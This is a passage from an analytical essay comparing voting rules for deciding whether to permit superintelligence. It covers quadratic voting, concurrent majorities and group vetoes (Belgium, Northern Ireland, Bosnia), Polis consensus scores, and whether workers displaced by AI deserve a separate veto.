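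The practice spread to other groups of legislators and to state agencies, according to *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, a summary by RadicalxChange, the organisation that ran the polls. A conservative think tank then sued, and in January 2024 the Denver District Court found that the anonymous polls broke the state's open meetings law (*Order Re: Determination of Questions of Law*, 2024). The court called quadratic voting itself "a lawful and acceptable practice" if legislators follow the laws on open meetings and records. Goodland (2024), in *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend money on*, reports that House Democrats replaced the system that April, but incorrectly describes the court as having ruled it illegal. The court's objection to secrecy among elected representatives would not apply to citizens casting secret ballots.

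### Uses in decisions about AI

Hardly anyone has used these rules to make decisions about AI. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) describes Inclusive.AI, a study in which 114 participants tried quadratic voting or weighted ranking, with equal or unequal voting power. The researchers asked them whether the method was fair and whether they felt able to influence the future of generative AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that people have explored community governance of AI alignment but have not put it into practice.

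Cryptocurrency communities have more experience with such rules, since many make decisions by online vote. Members usually get votes in proportion to the tokens they own, and some communities use quadratic voting to reduce the power of the largest holders. Much of the recent research on how people could cheat comes from this setting.

### Money and organised groups

In the original version of quadratic voting, people buy votes with real money. Votes rise with the square root of spending, which reduces the effect of wealth but doesn't remove it. If one person spends $25 million on votes and another spends $500, the first gets about 224 times as many votes, instead of 50,000 times as many. That would still be a strange way to decide whether AI companies may build superintelligence. Yet *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) argues that quadratic voting should make politics more equitable.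 Lalley and Weyl accept that using real money may be unjust when wealth is so unequal, and they prefer artificial credits. Giving everyone the same number of credits is a good answer as long as nobody can sell them.

Quadratic voting can tempt people to sell their votes because each person's first vote costs less than additional ones. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) gives the example of a voter with four coins, who can buy two votes herself or get four by secretly paying four apathetic people one coin each to cast one vote for her side. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) finds that quadratic voting can make bribery easier in some communities, depending partly on how much small voters care about the result.

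False identities have the same effect as bribes. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) shows that someone who splits their credits among *n* accounts multiplies their votes by the square root of *n*, so 100 accounts give them ten times the votes. A government that checks voters' identities can mostly prevent this, but an online consultation about AI might not be able to, especially now that software agents can open accounts easily.

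A disciplined group can gain extra influence without bribes or false names. A voter acting alone ignores how their votes benefit others on the same side. If five people agree to take one another's gains into account, each vote is worth five times as much to the group, so each member buys five times as many. Suppose a town has 64 mild opponents of building superintelligence, who buy one vote each, and 5 supporters who care three times as much. The supporters lose if they act alone, because they buy only 15 votes in total, but if they coordinate they buy 75 and win, provided that each has the 225 credits that 15 votes cost.

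A secret ballot makes such agreements harder to enforce, because members can't check how the others voted. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimates that collusion usually reduces efficiency, but only slightly in plausible cases. Another possible remedy is to discount votes from people who belong to the same groups. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) shows how to apply a modified crowdfunding formula to quadratic voting. But it would be hard to justify discounting truck drivers' votes because they belong to one union, when they may agree because they face the same threat.

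### Voters who misjudge the rule

People also make mistakes. In the California experiment, 40% of those using quadratic voting put everything into a single vote, though only 24% should have done so given the importance they had reported. About a quarter of the people with a bonus vote used it on something other than their top priority.

Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large electorate, and Weyl finds that some departures from perfect rationality might help the rule become efficient faster. The greater danger is that one side makes more mistakes than the other. Most bonus votes on the immigration proposal were against it, even though its supporters had given it more importance points than its opponents had. Few people were involved and the result may have been chance, but it shows how bonus votes can favor one side when the other cares more.

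Another problem is that rising prices for extra votes can push better-informed voters towards abstaining. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports this finding for cases where voters want the same thing but some know more about whether a proposal is good. A vote on superintelligence would partly fit this description, because nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction but people disagree about how likely it is.

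### Whoever writes the list

Voters with a fixed budget can only show how much they care about superintelligence compared with the other issues on the ballot. Casella and Sanchez give a formula for this. With 100 credits and values *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on for the listed issues, a voter who thinks that every vote has the same chance of mattering casts

votes on issue 1 = 10 × *u*₁ / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + …)

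Suppose getting their way on superintelligence is worth 3 to each of the 60 supporters and 6 to each of the 40 opponents. The table shows how the result depends on which second issue, if any, an official adds.

| Second issue on the ballot | Votes per supporter | Votes per opponent | Result on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm subsidies, worth 4 to supporters and 0 to opponents | 6 | 10 | Keep the prohibition, 400 to 360 |
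| Health care, worth 4 to supporters and 8 to opponents | 6 | 6 | Build, 360 to 240 |
| None | 10 | 10 | Build, 600 to 400 |

Nobody's opinion of superintelligence changes between the rows. An official who wanted superintelligence built could add an issue that its opponents care about deeply, so that they would have to divide their credits among more issues. In the health care row, the opponents care twice as much about everything, but this doesn't affect their votes because each person has the same budget. Some people will consider that fair, since it gives every citizen equal influence overall.

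An independent commission could choose the issues, or citizens could nominate them by petition. A longer list would make each added issue matter less. These safeguards would make manipulation harder, but someone would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

### A single vote on superintelligence

If superintelligence is the only question, voters have nothing else to spend credits on, so everyone spends all 100, however strongly they feel. Each person casts 10 votes, and the result is an ordinary headcount multiplied by ten. Storable votes fail in the same way, because everyone adds the bonus vote to the only issue available.

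Adding a few issues may not be enough. With *K* issues, a voter who spends all their credits on one gets √*K* times as many votes there as someone who spreads credits evenly. In case (a), the opponents need more than 1.5 times as many votes each as the supporters, which takes at least three issues if the supporters spread their credits evenly. In case (b), the 5% who favour building would need at least 164 issues to beat the 64% on the other side, if the 64% spread their credits evenly. The maximum advantage from concentrating credits depends on the number of issues, not on how much either side cares.

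Lalley and Weyl's design lets people save credits for future votes, which would give voters a reason to hold back even when the ballot has only one question. This works for road building or school funding, but someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone or end meaningful elections has much less reason to save. An enthusiast who expects it to solve most other political problems may not save either. The people who kept their credits would mostly be those who expected ordinary politics to continue, so the vote would partly measure how transformative people thought superintelligence would be.

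Turnout could provide some information about how much people care, even without vote credits, because voting takes time. In *Cloud Voting*, Gersbach and Kolleck (2026) propose using turnout to determine who has the final say. In the simplest version of their model, citizens make the decision when turnout is high and parliament makes it when turnout is low, because high turnout can be a sign that an issue matters to many people. This could stop a small, uninterested electorate from accidentally lifting a prohibition on superintelligence. Turnout wouldn't show which side cared more, because enthusiastic supporters and frightened opponents both raise it.

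Quadratic voting might be more useful for working out the terms of a decision than for making it. A government could give a representative sample of citizens 100 credits each to divide among possible conditions for building superintelligence, such as public ownership, a guaranteed income, outside safety tests or a ten-year delay. The results would show which conditions mattered most to opponents, and negotiators could start with those. People who reject superintelligence on any terms would need a separate way to record that, because otherwise they would look as if they would accept it on better terms.

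## Concurrent majorities and vetoes for each major group

Quadratic voting and storable votes combine everyone's votes into one total, so a large enough side can win even if a whole section of the country refuses to agree. An alternative is to ask each major group separately and go ahead only if all of them agree. The American politician John C. Calhoun called this a concurrent majority, as opposed to the "numerical" majority of a headcount. His best-known defence of it, *A Disquisition on Government*, was published posthumously in 1851 and is included in *Union and Liberty*, a collection of his writings.

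### Why Calhoun distrusted majorities

Calhoun argued that people feel what happens to them more intensely than what happens to others, so anyone with power tends to use it for their own benefit. Elections make officials answer to voters, but he thought they only moved power to the majority, whose members are as self-interested as any king.

Taxation was his main example. Suppose each of 100 citizens pays $100 in tax, and the majority spends the $10,000 on jobs and contracts for 60 of them. Each of the 60 gets back about $167, a gain of $67, while each of the other 40 loses $100. Everyone paid the same tax, but the government has moved $4,000 from the minority to the majority.

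Calhoun didn't expect a written constitution to prevent this, because the majority would control the officials who interpreted it. He didn't expect newspapers to either, since most spoke for one party or another. His remedy was to give each interest that a policy might harm a say in making laws or a veto on carrying them out. Each interest would decide by a majority of its own members.

The obvious objection is that nothing would ever get done. Calhoun replied that when people have to act, and can act only together, "the necessity of the case will force to a compromise". For example, twelve jurors usually agree on a verdict, although lawyers and judges may differ about the same evidence. He also expected groups to choose conciliatory leaders, because a leader the other groups disliked would get nothing from them.

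Calhoun's most extreme example was the old Polish parliament, where any member could veto a bill and everything else passed in the same session. That system lasted more than two centuries, but Calhoun admitted that Poland eventually fell because the principle, carried so far, made it easy for powerful neighbours to meddle in the choice of its kings. This concession is bigger than he seems to have noticed, because when one refusal can stop a decision, an outsider who wants to stop it has to win over only one participant. If each major group had a veto, an AI company could block a prohibition on superintelligence by winning over the leaders of one group.

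### What is left without slavery

Calhoun developed this theory mainly to protect slavery. He told the Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a good – a great good", and he wanted the slaveholding states to be able to block national laws that threatened it. The political scientist James Read, in Liberty Fund's *John C. Calhoun and the Merits of Minority Rights* (2021), asks why Calhoun saw white slaveholders as a minority in need of protection but not black slaves. Enslaved people were a majority in Calhoun's own state, South Carolina. Part of the answer is in the *Disquisition*, where Calhoun called it "a great and dangerous error" to suppose that everyone was equally entitled to liberty.

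Read thinks Calhoun's analysis of selfish majorities holds up better than his remedy, which seems right. A lasting majority can exploit a lasting minority even under fair voting rules, whatever the minority's cause, and a national total can hide that nearly everyone in one part of the country said no.

The veto itself is harder to defend. The veto that Calhoun presented as self-protection would have protected slaveholders' power to harm other people, who had no veto of their own. So before giving any group a veto over superintelligence, it makes sense to ask whether the group would be protecting itself or something it does to others. It also matters who gets no veto, since a rule based on today's organised groups of American adults would leave out children and almost everyone abroad.

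Calhoun also assumed that the members of an interest want the same thing, so each could trust the group's majority to speak for them. If 55% of a group's members want superintelligence and 45% are terrified of it, the group votes yes and the frightened members are no better off than in a national vote.

Read thinks another of Calhoun's blind spots is common in polarised countries. People come to fear that losing a single political contest means losing everything forever, so they turn to extreme measures such as nullification, in which a state declares a federal law void. This fear is usually exaggerated, but it might not be in a vote on superintelligence.

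### Lijphart's power sharing

Group vetoes have a more respectable modern defence. In the late 1960s the Dutch-born political scientist Arend Lijphart set out to explain why some deeply divided countries, including his own, were stable democracies when existing theories predicted trouble. He called their system consociational democracy, which means that the main groups share power instead of competing for all of it. It has four parts:

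- **Grand coalition.** Leaders of all the main groups govern together.
- **Mutual veto.** Each group can block decisions that threaten its vital interests.
- **Proportionality.** Groups receive seats, public jobs and public money roughly in line with their size.
- **Group autonomy.** Each group runs its own affairs where it can, such as schools or broadcasting in its own language.

Lijphart considered the grand coalition the most important part. The veto supplements it, because ministers from a small group could otherwise lose every vote in the government.

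*The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (McCulloch, 2017) quotes three reasons Arend Lijphart gave in 1977 to expect that groups would seldom use their vetoes. A group that blocks others too often invites them to block it in return. Having the veto makes a group feel secure, so it has less need to use it. And everyone can see that constant blocking would bring government to a halt.

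### Belgium, Northern Ireland and Bosnia

*Minority Vetoes in Consociational Democracies* (Herenda, 2020), a master's thesis, offers a check on this prediction by comparing vetoes in three national or regional parliaments.

| Veto | Who can start it | What happens next | Recorded uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium's alarm bell | Three-quarters of the members of one language group | The cabinet, which has equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers, reconsiders the bill | 2 by 2019 |
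| Northern Ireland's petition of concern | Any 30 members of the Assembly | The measure needs support from both unionists and nationalists | 159 by October 2019 |
| Bosnia's vital national interest veto | A majority of the Bosniak, Croat or Serb delegates in the upper house | The bill needs a majority of each people's delegates, and the Constitutional Court can settle disputes | 17 by early 2020 |

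Belgium comes closest to what Lijphart predicted. Herenda points out that the cabinet drafts up to 90% of the laws that pass, and ministers from both language groups have already agreed to those. Both uses of the alarm bell concerned bills from individual members of parliament. Using it is also risky, since a cabinet that can't settle the dispute may fall. Herenda connects the second use, in 2010, with the fall of a government. Belgium then went about 540 days without an elected government, so a rarely used veto doesn't guarantee that government runs smoothly.

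Belgium requires a true concurrent majority on a few questions. Article 4 of its constitution, as given in Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*, requires a law that moves the boundaries of the language regions to win a majority in each language group and two-thirds of all the votes.

A veto may also outlast the division that produced it. In December 2025 the Belgian cabinet approved draft laws to abolish a separate alarm bell procedure for ideological minorities in the parliaments of the language communities (news.belgium.be, *Afschaffing van de alarmbelprocedure in de parlementen van de gemeenschappen*, 2025). Parts of the procedure date from 1971.

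In Northern Ireland, unionists want to stay in the United Kingdom and nationalists want a united Ireland. A petition of concern makes an ordinary vote in the Assembly require the support of 60% of all members and 40% of each bloc, according to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*. McCulloch counts 7 petitions between 1998 and 2003, 33 from 2007 to 2011, and 118 from 2011 to 2016. Those 118 petitions concerned only 33 issues, because members can petition several times against one bill.

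Petitions increased partly because the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had more than 30 members for some years and could file one without anyone else's help. It filed more than 70 between 2011 and 2016. Many petitions concerned issues that divide the two communities, such as Irish-language schooling and the Union flag on driving licences. But members also used them on welfare reform, on marriage equality, and to avoid scrutiny of their own conduct. The veto on marriage equality worked against gay people, who had no veto because they are not one of the two protected blocs.

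McCulloch still defends letting groups decide what their vital interests are. A fixed list can leave out something that later matters, and whoever is strongest when the constitution is written may choose the list. A list drawn up in 1998 would probably not have included superintelligence.

Reformers tried to make the petition a last resort. Under the Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022, 30 members have to present a petition and 30 have to confirm it after a waiting period. In January 2026, however, the Assembly's principal deputy speaker confirmed that the Assembly had not yet introduced the necessary rules of procedure, according to a statement from the SDLP, an opposition party (*O'Toole*, 2026).

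Blocking may also have moved to a separate veto that ministers hold inside Northern Ireland's government. *Briefing note on the NI Ministers Elections and PoC Bill* (2021), by the Belfast human rights group CAJ, reports that ministers used this veto six times from 2011 to 2016 and had already matched that number early in the term that began in 2020. It suggests that the veto was replacing the petition, and that recorded uses show only a small part of its effect, because ministers don't bring forward proposals they expect someone to block.

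The same problem makes Bosnia's figures misleading. The 1995 peace agreement gave vetoes to Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. The vital interest veto was used only 17 times in about 25 years, 15 of them by Bosniaks, the largest group. Serb politicians have an easier way to block laws, because representatives from one of the country's two regions can stop a bill by themselves in the lower house. Between 2006 and 2010, parliament passed 175 laws, and representatives from the mainly Serb region rejected 50 bills in this way. Bahtić-Kunrath (2018), in *Of veto players and entity-voting*, considers this regional veto an important reason why Bosnia tends to stick with the status quo. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, concluded in 2005 that the main problem with Bosnia's vetoes was their preventive effect, since politicians don't propose bills that are sure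 to fail.

Politicians can also use a veto to extract unrelated concessions. The N1 article *Dodik's SNSD blocks decision-making in BiH Parliament over law on Constitutional Court* reports that a Serb minister refused to support any bill until foreign judges left the Constitutional Court. A group with a veto over superintelligence could likewise withhold its consent until it got a tax cut.

When one of these systems deadlocks, another authority can often act. Belgium's regions, for example, hold most of the powers that matter in daily life. Of the 115 motions that drew petitions in Northern Ireland from 2011 to 2016, Herenda traces 38 into laws the Assembly later passed and another 34 into laws passed by the British Parliament. No higher authority could step in for a globally binding decision about superintelligence. A deadlocked American vote would leave the question to companies or other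 countries.

### Whether vetoes keep the peace

Power sharing has a mixed record. Wolff and Cordell's *Power sharing* lists eight classic examples of consociational democracy. Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium had long periods of stability, but Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia did not. Four out of eight shouldn't be read as a success rate, because countries usually adopt power sharing when they already fear violence, and such countries are more likely to be unstable under any system.

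The political theorist Brian Barry argued in 1975 that Lijphart had not shown that power sharing caused the stability. Switzerland decides many major questions by referendum, which a minority can lose. Its language and religious divisions also cut across each other, so a French-speaking Catholic shares a language with some citizens and a church with others. Barry suspected that such countries might have been peaceful without power sharing. He also doubted that a method suited to religious groups with strong organisations would work for ethnic groups that disagree about whether to share a country.

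Lijphart replied that Switzerland's government, a standing coalition of the main parties and language groups, counts as power sharing by any reasonable definition. He also challenged his critics to name a better system, since majority rule had done badly in deeply divided societies.

Donald Horowitz, a scholar of ethnic conflict, thought that power sharing relies too much on the goodwill of leaders. A leader who compromises can lose supporters to a rival who accuses them of selling out, and the leaders of a majority have little reason to give up power. As an alternative, Horowitz proposed election rules that make candidates seek votes outside their own group. For example, voters could rank the candidates, so that second choices from another group can decide who wins. He later warned that where minorities have vetoes, "immobilism is a strong possibility", and that it can be very hard to undo.

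Lijphart answered that ranked voting in single-member districts is still majority rule. Members of a small group would often have to choose between candidates from larger groups, though most of them want their own representatives. He thought leaders have an incentive to share power because the likely alternative is having no power or continuing to fight.

Butenschøn (1985), in *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, reviewed the early debate and found the theoretical arguments against Lijphart strong. The best defence of vetoes is probably practical. Crupi (2023), in a law review article, quotes the political scientist Andrew Reynolds as writing that Bosnia had to choose "between consociational democracy and no democracy at all".

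This defence doesn't apply well to superintelligence. People who disagree about it mostly live together peacefully, and Americans can keep holding elections even if no group has a veto. A case for group vetoes would have to rest on fairness, or on how bad and permanent a wrong decision could be. A national supermajority addresses the second concern more simply.

### Opponents who live everywhere

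Group vetoes protect a minority only if it makes up most of some group. Suppose the 40 opponents in the hundred-citizen example are spread evenly, so that every region, religion and party splits 60 to 40 in favour of building superintelligence. Each group then approves by majority vote, and the concurrent majority produces the same result as a headcount, however strongly the 40 feel.

Now suppose the same 40 people all live in an eastern region of 50, and everyone in the western region of 50 is in favour. The east votes 40 to 10 against and blocks the decision, even though nobody has changed their mind or cares more than before.

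American opinion looks more like the first case. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all supported the Sanders and Casar bill, so giving each group a veto on building would add little to a national vote. The nine-point gap between the parties is far smaller than the divide over sovereignty in Northern Ireland.

If the familiar groups don't fit, somebody has to draw new ones, and how they draw them can decide the result. With *k* groups of equal size, a blocking majority in one group needs only slightly more than 1/(2*k*) of the population, which is about 25% with two groups and 5% with ten. In case (b), the 5% or so who like the current unregulated development could come close to a veto on a prohibition if they were all in one of ten groups. Adding groups also lowers the chance that all of them approve. If each group independently has a 90% chance of approving, the chance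 that all approve is 81% with two groups and 35% with ten.

A veto doesn't require strong feelings. If a group of 40 in a society of 100 decides by majority, 21 mildly annoyed members can block something that the other 79 citizens badly want. Lijphart could reply that leaders won't use a veto over mild annoyance, but the DUP's petitions suggest that some will.

Group autonomy suits superintelligence even less well. In Belgium, Dutch and French speakers can have separate schools because one community's lessons don't affect the other's children very much. A town or a church could refuse to use superintelligence in its schools and hospitals, and perhaps it should have that right. But it would still share a labour market, an army and a planet with everyone who did use it. Autonomy can let each group decide, within limits, how it uses a system, but it can't let each group decide whether the system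 exists.

Without autonomy, groups have to rely more on the veto. Lijphart expected vetoes to be rare, partly because groups would settle their most sensitive questions separately and partly because a group that used its veto would fear retaliation. That fear depends on there being many later decisions. A group that thinks superintelligence will permanently settle who has power has little reason to worry about what others may block later.

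### Vetoes favour the default

A veto stops a change, so its effect depends on what happens without that change. Suppose supporters and opponents of superintelligence each control one group, and a new law needs both groups to agree.

| Starting point | What the veto blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The law prohibits superintelligence | Lifting the prohibition | Nobody may build |
| No law prohibits it | Passing a prohibition | Companies may build |
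| A prohibition expires in five years unless both groups renew it | Renewing the prohibition | Companies may build after five years |

The first and third rows could describe the same country, with the same opinions and the same prohibition, except that one prohibition has an expiry date. Supporters of building superintelligence could therefore gain more by adding an expiry date than by persuading several million people.

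As of December 2026 the United States is in the second row, so giving every major group a veto over new AI laws would protect the companies, even in case (b). Calhoun's own version would help them even more because it also covers the enforcement of existing laws, so a group that favoured superintelligence could stop the government from enforcing a prohibition. Calhoun was worried about what governments do to people, but here private companies are building the technology and the government would have to act to stop them.

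Calhoun's claim that necessity forces compromise also depends on the default. Suppose the two groups value the possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Value to supporters | Value to opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Building without conditions | 3 | −5 |
| Building under strict conditions | 2 | −1 |
| Prohibition | 0 | 0 |

When each group has a veto, the group that likes the default best can keep it by rejecting the natural compromise, strict conditions. If prohibition is the default, the opponents reject the compromise because they value prohibition at 0 and strict conditions at −1. If building without conditions is the default, the supporters reject the compromise because they value that default at 3 and strict conditions at 2.

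The compromise would succeed if both groups thought failing to agree would be worse. Suppose each believed that a hostile country would otherwise build superintelligence first, and valued that outcome at −6. Both would then accept strict conditions, as in Calhoun's jury example. Politicians therefore have a reason to exaggerate the foreign threat.

Compensation can also help when prohibition is the default. If the supporters handed over 1.5 of their gain, perhaps through taxes that paid for a guaranteed income, each group would end up with 0.5 instead of the 0 that both get from prohibition. A veto can therefore lead to a better deal for the people who would otherwise lose, but not for people like the monk, who wouldn't drop their objection for any amount of money.

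Lijphart's mutual veto cannot be neutral here, because companies will either build superintelligence or not while the two sides block each other. Irreversibility is a good reason to make prohibition the default, but that argument has to come first, since a veto rule alone gives no reason to choose either default.

### Finding the groups from people's opinions

Software can avoid the problem of choosing groups in advance. Polis is an online tool where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements from others. A program then groups people with similar voting patterns. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes these groups as subsets of the participants who tend to agree with each other. A truck driver and a philosopher might end up in the same group because they voted alike.

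Polis then ranks statements by group-informed consensus, which multiplies together the share agreeing in each group:

score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …

Suppose Polis divides the hundred citizens into groups of 60 and 40, and they vote on two statements about superintelligence.

| | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Build it as soon as scientists call it safe" | 90% (54 people) | 15% (6 people) | 60% | 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 |
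| "Build it only under public ownership" | 70% (42 people) | 50% (20 people) | 62% | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |

The two statements are almost equally popular overall, but the second scores more than two and a half times as high because its support doesn't depend on one group. The real calculation also adds a few imaginary votes to each group, so that a handful of early votes can't produce a share of 0% or 100%, but they hardly change the scores in groups this large.

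According to The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, a small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring well even if every other group supports it unanimously. In that respect, the score works like a weaker form of Calhoun's veto.

Other measures have the same aim. The platform Remesh usually starts with named groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group. This can rank statements differently from Polis, which multiplies the groups' agreement rates. A statement with 90% and 40% agreement scores higher than one with 60% and 55% when the rates are multiplied (0.36 against 0.33), but lower when only the lowest rate counts (40% against 55%). Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X, shows a note when people who have usually disagreed with each other in the past agree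 that it is helpful.

We can apply legal rules for divided societies to the same numbers. Northern Ireland's test requires 60% support overall and 40% in each group, so it would reject the first statement and accept the second. Belgium's test requires two-thirds overall and a majority in each group, so it would reject both. For superintelligence, something like the Northern Irish test seems more sensible, because it lets a group block a proposal it overwhelmingly rejects without letting a bare majority of that group block everyone else.

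### What a consensus score can't decide

The score is better at finding proposals that people on both sides can accept than at settling a direct conflict. Suppose the groups in case (b) have 95 and 5 members. "Keep the prohibition" gets 95% agreement in the large group and 5% in the small one, and "lift the prohibition" gets the reverse, so both score 0.0475. More than 90 of the 100 citizens want to keep the prohibition, but the score doesn't reflect that majority because it ignores group size. Choosing between the two proposals would still require another rule, and if that rule was to do nothing until a proposal scored well, the default would again remain in place.

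A fixed threshold for public buy-in is also hard to set, because the score falls as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80% agreement in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. An official could correct for this by taking the *n*th root for *n* groups, which gives 0.8 in both cases. But the result would still depend on the program that forms the groups and on which statements people happened to submit. If most statements were about jobs, the groups might divide over jobs and hide a disagreement about extinction.

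Another limitation is that Polis counts agreement but not its strength. The score protects the intense minority in case (a) only if its members vote alike on enough statements for the program to classify them as a group. An organised campaign or the staff of an AI company could deliberately vote alike to meet this condition.

Polis has had a small role in decisions about AI. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Polis found two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements. The organisers used the principles with broad support across both groups to train an experimental model.

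That exercise was about how a chatbot should behave, and the participants took for granted that the company would build one. Asking whether anyone should build superintelligence would probably divide people more sharply. Polis could still help by showing which conditions both groups would accept, and when a majority of, say, 60% comes almost entirely from one group.

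## Should displaced workers and other affected groups give separate assent?

A veto for each region, party or language group does little to protect truck drivers who expect to lose work to AI, because they are a minority in each group. Another possible rule would require separate assent from displaced workers, meaning their approval as a group in addition to that of the whole public. If they refused, a prohibition on superintelligence would stay in place even if most citizens wanted to end it.

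### A say for everyone affected

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea behind this proposal to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's code of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The principle is appealing because people without a say are, as Warren (2017) puts it in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, subject to forces over which they have little or no control. Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but worried that it led to absurd results. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

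In a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the political theorist Robert Goodin considered what would follow if everyone affected by a decision had a vote on it. A government can't hold a vote among only the people its decision will affect, because nobody knows what the decision will be until the vote. Goodin concluded that the electorate must include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepts that this leads to one worldwide electorate in which everyone may vote on everything. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he adds that voting only with our neighbours made sense when they were the people who affected us most, which is often no longer true.

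A company in California that builds superintelligence could put a call-centre worker in Manila out of a job, and that worker currently has no say. Goodin's principle would give the worker one vote among billions, with no extra weight for having more to lose, so it supports a larger electorate but not separate assent.

*Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) argues that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, and that feeling strongly doesn't by itself justify extra power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept one person, one vote for general elections, where they think stakes are usually roughly equal.

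They also let losses to the badly off count for more. Each person's weight is the difference between *f*(well-being if one option wins) and *f*(well-being if the other wins), where *f* rises more slowly as people become better off. Suppose *f* is the square root, and building superintelligence would displace 10 of 100 citizens.

| | Well-being under a prohibition | Well-being if companies build | Weight of each | Total weight |
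|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 displaced workers | 25 | 9 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 20 |
| 90 other citizens | 100 | 104 | 10.198 − 10 = 0.198 | 17.8 |

The 90 gain 360 in total and the 10 workers lose only 160, but the workers win the weighted vote by 20 to 17.8. With other numbers they could lose. Proportional power is therefore weaker than a veto, which would let the workers block superintelligence however much everyone else stood to gain.

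Brighouse and Fleurbaey also insist on measuring stakes separately for each pair of options. Suppose a third option is to build and have the 90 fully compensate the 10 displaced workers. The workers have nothing at stake in the choice between this option and the prohibition, because they end up at 25 either way. In the choice between building with and without compensation, they have a total weight of 20, against about 7.9 for everyone else. So the principle gives displaced workers a great deal of power over the terms, but much less over whether to build once the terms are good.

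One worry is that owners of AI shares also have large stakes. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, agree that votes should be weighted by how much a decision affects each person, but reply that a large sum of money isn't necessarily a strong interest. A billionaire who loses $100 million can live as before, unlike a translator who loses a career. This reply is convincing, but it depends on an official who can judge what each loss means for a person's life. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that they offer a general direction rather than a ready-made method.

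### The displaced workers' argument

Someone who wants a veto for displaced workers needs a stronger argument than proportional stakes. It might go like this:

1. Building superintelligence would take away some people's livelihoods.
2. Those people would lose far more than other citizens.
3. In an ordinary vote, other citizens could outvote them.
4. A collective decision that would do a minority so much harm should not go ahead without that minority's agreement.

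People would lose their livelihoods to superintelligence almost by definition, since it could do most office jobs. The evidence on job losses so far is mixed, and it comes from much weaker systems.

Some of the clearest signs of harm are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in occupations more exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. *You’re (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds a 12% fall in employment over ten quarters for workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Another bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), estimates that graduates with the most exposed majors start out with employment 5 percentage points lower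 and earnings 13% lower.

Other researchers doubt that AI explains much of this. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix of occupations has changed at a pace comparable to earlier technological shifts, though its method could miss damage in a small part of the economy. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that AI is not the primary or sole cause of graduate unemployment. The Census Bureau's paper on hiring found an immediate drop after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when few employers had reorganised work around it. Interest rates were rising sharply then and may explain part of the drop.

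Some workers may lose income to AI even if they keep their jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in exposed occupations. It estimates that 5.8 million workers lose a combined $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

The claim that displaced workers would lose far more than others becomes weaker as AI becomes more capable. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that automation and other trends may force about 11 million Americans, around 7% of workers, to change occupation over the next decade. Others could easily outvote a minority that small. But if superintelligence displaced 70% of workers, those workers could stop it in an ordinary vote and wouldn't need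 a veto. Separate assent is most useful for AI that ruins a few occupations and spares the rest, which may not describe superintelligence. And if superintelligence might kill everyone, displaced workers have no more to lose from that than anyone else.

These workers would need a veto in case (a), where a majority mildly favors building and would outvote them. In case (b) they are safe without one because the majority already opposes building.

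The last premise is the hardest to defend, because serious harm to a minority can justify compensation without justifying a veto. Typists had no veto over word processors, and if every threatened trade had been able to stop the technology that replaced it, most people would be much poorer. Lifting a prohibition would be a deliberate public act, whereas no government ever decided whether offices should buy word processors. But governments also deliberately take people's homes to build roads, and the US Constitution requires them to pay the owner a fair price but doesn't require the owner to agree.

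### A hearing, a payment or a veto

People who say that displaced workers "should have a say" may mean that the workers should have one of three rights. The first is a right to be heard, so that officials must listen and reply before deciding. The second is a right to compensation, so that the decision can go ahead only if somebody makes up the workers' losses. The third is a right to refuse, whatever anyone offers them.

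Affected groups have a very strong case for a hearing, because a hearing imposes little on anyone else and officials may learn something. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues for citizens' rights to deliberate about how AI systems use data, what their objectives are and how people can seek redress. But a government can hear from 10 million workers without changing its plans.

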